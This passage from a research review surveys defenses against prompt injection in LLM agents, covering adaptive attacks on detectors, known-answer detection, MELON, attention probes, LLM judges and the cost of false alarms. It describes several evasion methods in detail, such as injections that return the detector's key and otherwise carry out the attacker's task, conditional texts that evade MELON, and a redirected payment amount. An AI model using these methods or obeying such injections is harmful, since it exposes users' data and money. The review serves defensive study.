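| CaMeL | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% / 4.4% | 3.3% / 3.9% |

All four did much better than PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, only CaMeL had a clear advantage, and DRIFT did worse than PIGuard. Ma and colleagues point out that DRIFT's language-model judge works much like a filter, so an attacker can try to fool it. Several of these researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test of that defense would be useful.

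Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success rates below 10% on action-open requests with these two models. Progent's rules often limited the agent to read-only tools for such requests, so it could not carry out a harmful action no matter how the attacker worded the injection. But on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the adaptive attack got past Progent in five of the 24 action-open cases.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues report a second test of Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026). They ran AgentDojo tasks three times on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Progent reduced the static attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their own adaptive attack on the defended agent succeeded in only 2.6% of cases. Ma and colleagues also found, on GPT-4o-mini, that adapting the attack did not raise its success rate against Progent.

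However, the test was much weaker than its title suggests. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template with Progent's design in mind and did not revise it when it failed. The template described the malicious action as harmless and already authorized, hoping to get Progent's language model to loosen the rules. The researchers suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. No attack worked in the office environment even without a defense, so the comparison depends on the banking and Slack environments. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds defenses of this type, but they acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

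Restricting an agent's actions does not solve the problem of delegation either. If the user asks the agent to pay whoever the bill names, the payee has to come from the bill. A rule strict enough to stop a payment to an attacker would also block the legitimate one. Narisetty and colleagues note that existing systems respond by asking the user to approve the action, which lets an attacker try to deceive the user and can wear down the user's attention. These defenses also do not stop an injection that only makes a summary misleading, because the agent takes no forbidden action. Like detectors, they can also keep the agent from finishing legitimate tasks.

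### How realistic are these attackers?

Adaptive attacks can succeed without the full budget of 800 queries for each case, which may be unrealistic. The medians in Nasr and colleagues' tests were far lower, and Ma and colleagues' attacker needed only six rounds. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attack success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

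An attacker can test injections in private before sending any to the target. ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all free to download, and anyone can set up an agent behind them. Testing on the target itself is riskier, because dozens of flagged invitations from one sender could alert the operator before any of them worked. A detector that its owner keeps secret is harder to test against, although an attacker may be able to open an account with the same service and send injections to it.

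An attack optimized against one detector may do little against a different one. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a string optimized to evade a detector that reads a small model's internal activations. The string cut that detector's detection rate from 100% to 48%, but it lowered the rate of ProtectAI's text classifier only from 62.5% to 60%. The two detectors work very differently, and the string exploited details of one model's activations. An ordinary-looking request might still evade several text classifiers at once if they were trained on similar attacks.

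Besides using the detector's scores, Nasr and colleagues' attacker could adjust its text to one user request, and a case counted as broken after a single success. The 90% for ProtectAI's detector is therefore the share of cases broken at least once, not the share of emails carrying such a text that would succeed. Ma and colleagues' measure is closer to the latter, since one text had to work across the different requests that might lead an agent to read it.

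Ma and colleagues also say that the earlier study's results depended on feedback from human experts, which would make them hard to reproduce. Nasr and colleagues say that the automated search ran without human guidance and that the competition was a separate experiment. They defend their generous assumptions by citing the standard computer security principle that a defense should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. In their view, a defense is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day's use of a GPU cluster.

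The age of the detectors is another limitation. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares 15 detectors, including several from 2026, with thresholds set to flag 1% of clean tool outputs. A 2026 detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on text resembling what agents read, caught 82.2% of one set of AgentDojo injections, while PIGuard caught 2.1%. All the attacks were static, and the study describes its detection rates as upper bounds on performance against an adaptive attacker. The comparison also matters for interpreting PIGuard's results in the other studies, where the static template succeeded in at most 1% of AgentDojo cases with PIGuard in place. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flags many clean outputs, and Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear how much of its resistance would remain at an acceptable false positive rate.

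### Tests on models of late 2026

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested much newer models in November 2026. Their attacker consisted of 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and their best texts and could make up to 320 queries in total. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the target agent call one specific tool unrelated to the user's request. Most of these goals were harmless, such as recording health measurements while the user was booking a tutor. Using such goals tests whether a model obeys instructions from outside content, separately from whether it recognizes a dangerous action.

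The table gives the success rates of the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Agent's model | Success within 150 queries | Success within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Newer models can therefore be far more resistant, but the attacker's model also matters. When the attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, it broke at most 1% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios within 150 queries. Kurakin and colleagues found that a stronger attacker was better at making the unrelated tool call look necessary for the user's task and at avoiding wording that the model would treat as suspicious. Its injections looked more ordinary, which should also make them harder for a text classifier to detect.

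These results do not measure that directly, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' external defenses. They left the defenses on in one smaller test, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash as the agent's model and the same 80 AgentDojo cases that Nasr and colleagues used. An attacker running on GLM-5.3 broke six of the 80 within 25 queries, while an older attack tool broke two. They did not repeat the test with the defenses off, so the low number could be due to the defenses, the model or the small query budget. The test does show that an attacker with few attempts can sometimes break a current commercial system with its defenses running.

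Models trained to resist injections can also do well against repeated attempts. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on small models that researchers had trained on varied attacks. The tests used 40 tasks, all of which simple attacks had already broken on an unprotected model. Against the trained models, attackers who rewrote their injections around 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of these tasks. Like most of Kurakin and colleagues' results, these figures measure the agent's own resistance and provide little evidence of what a detector would add.

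### Retraining, and the case for keeping detectors

Developers can add successful adaptive attacks to a classifier's training data, as Google does with the attacks in its catalog. Ma and colleagues consider this worthwhile, but note that an attacker can then run the same attack loop against the retrained classifier. The attacker can always respond last because the defender has to publish each detector first.

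Large collections of attacks may also contain less variety than their size suggests. In another experiment Zorz describes, one attack tool found 7,132 successful injections and a second found 4,282. Researchers retrained the same small model on each collection and tested both versions with new attacks. The version trained on the larger collection was hijacked in up to 47.5% of the 40 test tasks, and the other in up to 27.5%. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to tools that repeat one successful trick in different words. The experiment retrained an agent's model rather than a detector, but a classifier trained on thousands of rewordings would have the same gaps in its data.

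Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a broader defense, because they are easy to add and can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their results support this more for some detectors than others. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the static template's success rate from 30% to zero and ProtectAI's detector halved it, while Prompt Guard and Model Armor only reduced it to 26% and 28%. An operator cannot assume that a detector will stop even a well-known attack and has to test it on the agent's own inputs.

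Detectors also increase the number of queries an attacker needs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they raised the median from 13 to between 21 and 46. The extra queries are a minor inconvenience for an attacker who can practice on a private copy of the system. But if the attacker can only experiment on the live system, each flagged attempt gives the operator a chance to notice the attack, provided that somebody reviews what the detector flags.

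## Experiments on detectors that watch how the model reacts

An attacker can make an injection read like the text around it, but the injection still has to change what the agent does. Some detectors therefore measure how a text affects a model instead of how it is worded.

### Planting a secret

Known-answer detection turns a model's weakness for injections into an alarm. Before the agent reads an invitation, the software gives the text to a separate detection model, preceded by an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore what follows. The key is a random string, seven characters long in *DataSentinel* (2025). If the invitation is harmless, the model should return the key. If it contains an injection, the model may follow that instead, and the key will be missing from the output. With g for the detection model, s(k) for the instruction containing the key k, and x for the text, the rule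 is

flag x if k does not appear in g(s(k), x)

An off-the-shelf model can be very bad at returning the key when the input is clean. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral-7B on seven text tasks, such as spam detection and summarization. The model failed to return the key for 79% to 100% of clean inputs. DataSentinel fine-tunes the model to follow injected instructions more readily and to return the key when there are none. The fine-tuned model raised false alarms on at most 1% of clean inputs and caught every injection of a standard type.

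The design has a structural flaw, however. The key is in the same prompt as the attacker's text, so an attacker can refer to it without knowing it. Choudhary and colleagues wrote an injection that tells the model to return the key if it finds the detection instruction, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The share of injections that the detector misses is then

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is the probability that the model follows the detection instruction despite the injection, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injection, which now also produces the key. Training the model to follow injections lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂.

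DataSentinel caught 53.5% of these attacks when the injected task was summarization, which its training had covered, and between 1% and 13% for each of the other six tasks. In the attacker's best case, Claude Sonnet 4 performed the injected task correctly 88.8% of the time with the detector in place and 93.8% without it.

Choudhary and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning made the detector less robust, because the original Mistral-7B missed only 5% to 12% of the same attacks. This comparison is weak evidence, because the original model also flagged at least 79% of clean inputs, and a model that flags so many inputs will miss few attacks of any kind.

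They doubt that the flaw can be patched. Further training would cover only some of the countless ways to word such an injection. Hiding the detection instruction would not help much either, since the attacker only needs the model to behave differently when it has a real task. Testing every part of a text separately would take too much computation for long inputs.

This attack looks unusual because it consists entirely of instructions, and a text classifier might well flag it. Nasr and colleagues evaded DataSentinel with a less conspicuous attack, an optimized text that redefined the user's task in terms of the attacker's. They tested it on spam detection and sentiment analysis, and it got past the detector in every case. The model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defense.

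The key can also survive because the detection model ignores the injection. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested known-answer detection on six open models without special training. The AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, was about 0.98 on Gemma 2 2B and Mistral Nemo, 0.61 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.5 on three Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 models returned the key whether or not the text contained an injection.

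Known-answer detection protects an agent only if the texts that mislead the agent also mislead the detection model. This is harder to ensure when injections look like ordinary text. For example, a line in a bill that names the wrong payee can misdirect an agent paying the bill, but it gives the detection model no instruction to follow.

### Running the agent twice

*MELON* (2025) describes a detector that tests the agent's own model on the actual tool outputs:

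1. The agent handles the user's request as usual, and the software records the tool calls it proposes.
2. In a second run, the software replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt, such as a request to summarize the tool outputs.
3. The software flags an attack if a call in the normal run closely resembles any call from the second run.

The detector flags an attack if sim(c, h) > θ for some call c in the normal run and some stored call h from the second run, where sim measures similarity and θ is the threshold. The software stores every call from the second run because the same call may occur at different steps in the two runs.

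Summarizing text normally requires no tools, so if the second run creates a calendar event, the instruction to do so probably came from the invitation. The method needs no examples of attacks, but *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) notes that it doubles the computation needed to run the agent.

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on an agent running Llama 3.3 70B. Their automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without using any information about the defense, because it happened to find texts that worked only when the user's real request was present. When the search used full information about MELON, it produced texts that told the agent to follow the attacker's request only if it was doing more than summarizing, and these succeeded in 95% of cases. Participants in their competition produced another 69 successful injections.

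Nasr and colleagues attribute the 76% to chance, but the wording of successful injections may also have contributed. Against a different defense, which repeats the user's request after the outside content, one of their successful injections presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. MELON's second run omits the user's task, so the model would have less reason to take such a step. Tying an injection closely to the user's request could therefore help it evade MELON as well as make it look more ordinary.

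### Attention to the request and to the data

Other detectors read the model's internal state. When a model is about to produce a token, each of its many attention heads distributes weight over the earlier tokens. A method called Attention Tracker computes a focus score for each head:

focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

Here A(I) is the total attention to the user's request and A(D) is the total attention to the outside data. The developer uses labeled examples to select the heads whose focus drops clearly when an injection is present. The detector averages the focus of these heads and flags an input if the average is too low.

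A long tool output can lower the focus even when it contains no injection. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, a 20-token request has a focus of 0.5 next to a 20-token message and 0.05 next to a 380-token calendar record.

Kawasaki and Lee found that Attention Tracker performed close to chance on AgentDojo with most of the five model families they tested, and they attribute this to the long, structured tool outputs. They used only 51 AgentDojo cases and small models from 2023 and 2024. Their own version, which learns a weight for every attention head, did better on several benchmarks but still transferred poorly to AgentDojo. It needs training data from the setting where it will run.

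Shi and colleagues tried Attention Tracker on Gemma 2, also a small model from 2024. The detector caught 87% of the attacks from Beam Search, which contain random tokens, and 69% of the fluent ones from Actor Critic, but only at a threshold with a false positive rate of 10%.

### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

A detector that catches most injections may still miss the ones that work. Gupta and Tembey checked this for five internal signals on two open models from 2026, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs per model, and calculated the AUROC separately for attacks that the model followed and attacks that it did not. The signals were:

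- Attention Tracker's focus score
- an exposure probe, trained to tell from the model's state just before it responds whether it has encountered an injection
- a role probe, which measures how closely the model's internal representation of the outside text resembles that of a system message
- PIShield, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained on clean and injected prompts
- J-lens, which translates activations into words the model is close to producing, here used to find concepts related to attacks

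| Signal | Qwen3.6: successful attacks | Qwen3.6: failed attacks | Gemma 4: successful attacks | Gemma 4: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three signals were better at detecting attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model easily recognizes a blunt injection and can therefore refuse it, whereas a subtle one may be harder to recognize but influence the response more. If so, a detector that relies on recognition is weakest against ordinary-looking injections. PIShield's overall AUROC on Qwen3.6 was 0.793, but it did worse on the attacks that caused harm.

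Successful and failed attacks may also have differed in length, wording or source. On Gemma 4, 234 of the 569 successful attacks came from one recipe that added a directive endorsing the injected instruction, so some signals may have responded to that directive. On Qwen3.6, only 53 of the 800 successful attacks came from this recipe, yet the signals split in the same way, so the recipe is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

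The prompts also explicitly marked the boundary between the user's task and the outside content. After several tool calls, an agent's context may be much less orderly.

### What a high AUROC can hide

Attention Tracker's high AUROC on successful attacks, 0.949, averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would choose. Suppose that 5% of benign inputs, perhaps long tables, score higher than every injection, and the other 95% score lower. The AUROC would be 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 1% of benign inputs would have to be higher than every injection's score, so the detection rate would be zero.

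In a less extreme example, the scores of benign inputs and injections follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%:

| AUROC | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.949 | 49% |
| 0.887 | 27% |
| 0.637 | 3% |

The AUROCs in this table are Attention Tracker's on successful attacks for the two models and PIShield's on Qwen3.6. Actual detection rates could be higher or lower, because real scores may not follow bell curves and Gupta and Tembey did not set thresholds.

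### Predicting whether an injection will work

BASIS uses one probe to detect injections and another to predict whether the model will follow them. Both probes use the focus scores of all attention heads. The existence probe learns from clean and injected inputs, while the breach probe learns only from injected ones, labeled by whether the attack succeeded. The system rejects an input if

p(existence) > τ₁ and p(breach) > τ₂

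where p is each probe's estimated probability and τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds.

The breach probe helps BASIS avoid blocking inputs that the model can handle safely. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to classify the sentiment of 500 texts that contained injections, and it resisted 322 of them without a defense. The existence probe alone would have rejected all 322. With both probes, BASIS rejected 12.4% of those 322, while 1.6% of all the attacks got past the defense and succeeded.

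Qin and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 for the existence probe on all six models. Attention Tracker also scored 1.000 on these tests, but it was close to chance on AgentDojo. The tests used translation, summarization and other text tasks without tools, and mostly standard attack templates. The probe's score is therefore little evidence that it would find an ordinary-looking request in a calendar record.

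The existence probe was also mediocre at predicting which injected inputs would succeed as attacks, with an AUROC of 0.707 compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. The gap supports Gupta and Tembey's distinction between recognizing an injection and being influenced by it.

Qin and colleagues then gave attackers access to the probes' scores. They used two search methods: GCG, which usually produces gibberish, and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that favors fluent text. A different attack, which works left to right, is also called AutoDAN. They used each method to try to evade each probe, on one model and one task, with 50 samples per combination.

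GCG attacks on the breach probe lowered the share of successful attacks that BASIS caught from 94.0% to 73.3%, and raised the attack success rate with the defense in place from 0.6% to 24.0%, or 12 of the 50 samples. No attack got through in the other three combinations. The fluent attacks worked on the undefended model almost every time but never evaded BASIS. A perplexity filter might also catch many of the GCG texts that evaded BASIS. However, a stronger search could produce fluent text that evades the probes, just as later jailbreaks were both fluent and effective.

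### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as a judge of what the agent has read or is about to do. Shi and colleagues tested three versions with Gemini:

- The retrieved-data classifier is a separate model that receives the outside text and Gemini's response. It flags an attack if it considers "yes" a more probable answer than "no" when asked whether there is an injection.
- In self-reflection, Gemini itself receives a description of prompt injection and answers a similar question.
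- The user-instruction classifier is a separate model that receives only the user's request and Gemini's response, including any tool call. It judges whether the response is plausible given the request, and never receives the outside text.

The next table shows attack success rates on Gemini 2.0 in the test where an attacker tries to steal a passport number through a calendar invitation. The first figure in each cell is for attack texts developed without the defense, and the second is for texts developed against it.

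| Judge | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved-data classifier | 68.2% / 5.0% | 0.4% / 14.8% | 37.6% / 10.8% |
| Self-reflection | 44.2% / 54.6% | 21.2% / 66.2% | 18.0% / 26.0% |
| User-instruction classifier | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 0.4% / 3.0% |

The retrieved-data classifier also had very high false positive rates. When Shi and colleagues tested it on summaries of spam emails without injections, it flagged 31.1% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With Flash, it flagged this harmless spam more often than it flagged the Actor Critic attacks (63.6%) or the Beam Search attacks (71.1%).

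The choice of judge may explain much of this. Shi and colleagues used ShieldGemma, a model trained to recognize content that violates safety policies, and spam resembles such content. They expect a judge trained specifically on injections to raise fewer false alarms.

Self-reflection caused far fewer false alarms, 0% with Flash and 2% with Pro. But its detection rate varied from 22.8% to 81.6% across three descriptions of prompt injection. Attacks developed against self-reflection on Gemini 2.0 succeeded more often with all three methods.

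The user-instruction classifier did best, with an attack success rate of at most 3.0%. It never receives the attacker's text, so that text cannot influence it directly. An attacker would have to make Gemini write a tool call whose contents mislead the classifier.

The test also suited this judge. The user asked for a summary of an invitation, while the attack had to make Gemini edit the event. A summary requires no edits, so the judge could identify the attack from the type of tool call alone.

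The judge has much less evidence to use when the attacker's aim resembles the user's. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to forward work emails to their work account. An injection could make the assistant forward the emails to the attacker instead. The user did ask the assistant to forward emails, and the judge may have no information that shows which address is correct.

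This kind of judge can also raise false alarms when a legitimate action seems unrelated to the request. If a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the judge cannot identify which actions are on the list without reading it. Shi and colleagues did not measure the classifier's false positive rate, so its low attack success rates may come with many blocked legitimate tasks.

### An ordinary action with one detail changed

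*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that add an action from attacks that redirect one the user wanted. In its example, a user asks an agent to collect money from friends who have not paid for a dinner. The agent reads the user's note about the dinner and a list of past payments, which includes a message from a friend named Stephen. An injection in Stephen's message makes the agent request $300 from another friend, Jamie, instead of the $31 in the user's note.

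This attack could look ordinary to each kind of detector:

- Known-answer detection works only if the injected text distracts the detection model from returning the key. A false statement about what Jamie owes might not.
- MELON's second run has no reason to request money from anyone, so there may be no matching tool call.
- Attention Tracker and BASIS compare attention to the user's request with attention to outside data. The agent has to read outside data to do this task, and both the correct amount and the false one are in that data.
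- The user-instruction classifier receives a request to collect dinner money and a tool call that does so. It might question $300, but probably not $45.

These predictions are based on how the detectors work, and an actual injection might still leave a trace that one of them can find. Wang and colleagues tested MELON and several other defenses against adaptive attacks on three realistic benchmarks, and the tests covered added and redirected actions. None of the defenses consistently combined strong security with strong utility.

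Even the attack in the dinner example could be detected, because the false amount contradicts the user's own note. A system that tracks where each detail of a tool call comes from could block the payment request, but it would have to treat the user's note, and not Stephen's message, as the authority on the amount. Neither the wording of the message nor a generally normal reaction from the model shows which source has that authority.

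## What false alarms cost in operation

A detector also flags some harmless text, whatever signal it uses. An agent reads far more harmless texts than injections, so a false positive rate that looks small in a test can produce thousands of false alarms a day.

### How many alerts are real

Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real:

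P(injection | flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a company's agents read a million inputs a day, 10 of which contain an injection. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 9 of the injections and about 10,000 benign inputs, so only 0.09% of its alerts would be real. Catching the tenth injection would raise that share to only 0.1%.

For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only nine false alarms a day, a false positive rate of about 0.0009%. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the detector on about 333,000 benign inputs without a false alarm.

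*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer systems. Its example is a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches only 70%. Whether an operator can believe an alarm therefore depends much more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate.

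A detector whose alerts are mostly false can still be useful. In the example with a million inputs, it cuts the injections that reach an agent from ten a day to one. Whether that is worth 10,000 false alarms depends on how much trouble each false alarm causes.

### Detection at very low false positive rates

Most published tests of injection detectors use a default threshold or a false positive rate of about 1%. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested rates as low as 0.05% because they expected benign inputs to vastly outnumber injections. They trained detectors of several sizes on 20,000 texts and compared them with existing detectors on about 24,000 other texts. The table gives the detection rate at each false positive rate.

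| Detector | AUROC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield (184 million parameters) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two versions of PromptShield have similar AUROCs, but the larger one detects more than twice as many injections at a false positive rate of 1%. Prompt Guard has a higher AUROC than PIGuard but a lower detection rate at that false positive rate.

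Even with the best result, most alerts would be false when injections are rare. With a million inputs a day, ten of them injections, the larger PromptShield at a 0.05% false-positive rate would raise about 500 false alarms and catch about five injections, so roughly 1% of its alerts would be real.

These figures are probably optimistic for agents. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test texts themselves, a choice they later regretted. A false alarm rate of 0.05% allowed at most 12 false alarms in the whole test set, so the lowest rates are imprecise. The test also used mostly simple attack templates and left out tool calls.

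An operator who protects a single application only has to handle that application's data, but a model provider also has to let through ordinary chat. Adding chat to the training data greatly reduced false alarms on chat, but at one strict threshold it lowered the detection rate on application data from 70.9% to 53.7%.

Developers' figures may not hold on other data. Meta reported a detection rate of 71% for Prompt Guard at a false positive rate of 1%, but Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8%. *PIShield* (2025) varied Prompt Guard's threshold on several datasets and found that the false positive rate, the miss rate or both were high at every setting.

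Figures from operators would be more informative because they would reflect real traffic. Gavish describes how Google measures its defenses by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with each defense switched on and off. Gavish mentions a lower attack success rate but gives no number for it, and no false positive rate.

### From false alarms to failed tasks

Agents often read many documents for one task, and a false alarm on any of them can spoil the result. If false alarms occur independently, the probability of at least one in n documents is

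1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

An agent that reads 50 documents per task has at least one false alarm in 39% of tasks if the detector's false positive rate is 1%, and in 5% of tasks if the rate is 0.1%. Keeping false alarms to 1% of tasks would require a rate of 0.02%. Scoring each sentence separately adds more chances for error. At a 1% false positive rate per sentence, a document of 20 harmless sentences loses at least one 18% of the time.

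In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A detector that misclassifies one booking system's template may flag every invitation from that system and almost nothing else. Most users would then never notice a problem, but the assistant would fail the booking system's customers every time they received one of these invitations.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much such errors reduce utility on AgentDojo without attacks.

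| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 61% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 54% |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 42% |

With PIGuard or ProtectAI's detector, the agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 38 of the 97 tasks instead of 72. Prompt Guard barely reduced the number of tasks completed, but it also stopped few attacks. It appeared to improve results on GPT-5 Mini, but this is probably chance, since removing text should not help an agent with harmless inputs. Differences of a few points in these tests therefore mean little.

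Ma and colleagues found similar losses on five other models, where PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector reduced the agent's utility by between a quarter and a half. A more capable model can't make up for text it never receives, so even the utility of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest model they tested, fell from 89.5% to 54.4% with PIGuard.

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of content. Each cell in the next table gives utility without a detector, then with PIGuard.

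| Agent's model | Banking | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% / 56% | 76% / 52% | 65% / 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63% / 81% | 95% / 52% | 70% / 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% / 44% | 81% / 48% | 60% / 10% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 94% / 100% | 95% / 43% | 80% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% / 56% | 95% / 71% | 55% / 15% |

PIGuard did no measurable harm to banking tasks but caused most travel tasks to fail, so a bank and a travel agency that tested it on their own data would reach opposite conclusions. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer, each of the two models tested completed only one task out of 60 when ProtectAI's detector was in use.

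The losses arise because agents need some of the text that detectors remove. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the bill may contain a request to transfer the total to a certain account. A filter that deletes this request because it looks like an instruction also deletes information the agent needs to make the payment. Other deletions are harder to notice. If the filter removes the sentence that moves a meeting to Thursday, the agent may report the old date, and the user has no reason to doubt it.

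Defenses that restrict an agent's actions can reduce its utility even more. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the same study, but utility was lower with CaMeL than with PIGuard on four of the five models. On GPT-4o-mini, utility was 67% with no defense, 44% with PIGuard and 26% with CaMeL.

Losses in a product could be smaller than these. A careful operator would tune the detectors to an acceptable false positive rate, which Nasr and colleagues did not do. A product can let the user open a withheld document, whereas the benchmark records a failure. But real assignments can involve many more documents than a benchmark task, which would increase the losses. The benchmark's environments are also small, with 16 to 21 tasks each in Ma and colleagues' tests, so a single task changes the result by about five points.

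### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Words that signal a crude injection also occur in ordinary text. *InjecGuard* introduced the NotInject test set to measure how often such words cause false alarms. The candidate trigger words ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of benign prompts. A language model and three people narrowed down the list, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three.

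The four open detectors tested in 2024 each flagged more than 40% of these harmless sentences. ProtectAI's detector, for example, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, with almost all of its attention weight on the word "ignore".

PIGuard's developers tried to remove this bias without training on NotInject. They ran a first version of their detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector with these texts included. PIGuard did much better on NotInject than the earlier open detectors. But on AgentDojo it reduced utility about as much as ProtectAI's detector did, so bias toward single words cannot explain all of the lost utility.

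Some newer detectors rarely react to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general safety classifiers on NotInject. Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. For Llama Guard 4, the rates were 0% and 2.7%. Two others, including the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, flagged nothing. A low false alarm rate is only useful alongside a detection rate, since a detector that never flags anything has no false alarms. *InjecGuard* had found that the older Llama Guard 3 raised few false alarms on NotInject but missed many attacks.

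*PIDS-Bench* includes a harder set of 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and the behavior of language models. Of these, 872 were selected by topic from public collections of chats and instructions. The other 600 are original prompts written to resemble attacks.

The DeBERTa detector trained on the benchmark flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts but 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the specially written ones. ProtectAI's detector flagged 22% of the whole set. Even a simple list of suspicious phrases flagged 23% of these harmless prompts, though it caught only 3.5% of attacks in the benchmark's main test.

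No threshold gave any of the three detectors trained on the benchmark both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector scored 32% of the harmless prompts at 0.9 or higher, so most of its errors were far from the usual threshold of 0.5.

Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on the specially written prompts, but the rate on the public prompts remained far above 10%. Further analysis linked most of these errors to prompts structured like injections, regardless of their source. This could explain why removing a bias against particular words helped PIGuard so little on agent tasks, where bills, to-do lists and messages contain many legitimate requests.

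The DeBERTa detector raised more false alarms after the benchmark's builders reformatted harmless prompts from the same set, in some cases to resemble tool outputs. It flagged 81% of the reformatted prompts.

*PIDS-Bench* warns against treating these numbers as rates for normal traffic. The overall false positive rate depends on what an agent reads. If 1% of a company's inputs resemble the public prompts and the rest are ordinary, the DeBERTa detector's overall rate would be about 1.5%. For a security team with half its inputs resembling those prompts, it would be about 16%.

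### Responding to a flag

The same false alarm can cost a fraction of a cent or ruin a day's work, depending on how the system responds.

| Response | Effect on a real injection | Cost of a false alarm | How an attacker can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the input | Keeps it from the agent | The agent loses the whole document | Add suspicious text to a document others need |
| Redact the flagged sentences | Removes it if every harmful part is flagged | The agent loses those sentences, perhaps unnoticed | Put an instruction and needed facts in one sentence |
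| Warn the user | Helps only if the user reacts in time | A moment of attention | Cause many false warnings first |
| Ask before a risky action | Stops the action if the user refuses | An interruption | Make the action look routine |
| Log the event | Stops nothing, but helps an investigation | An analyst's time | Flood the log |

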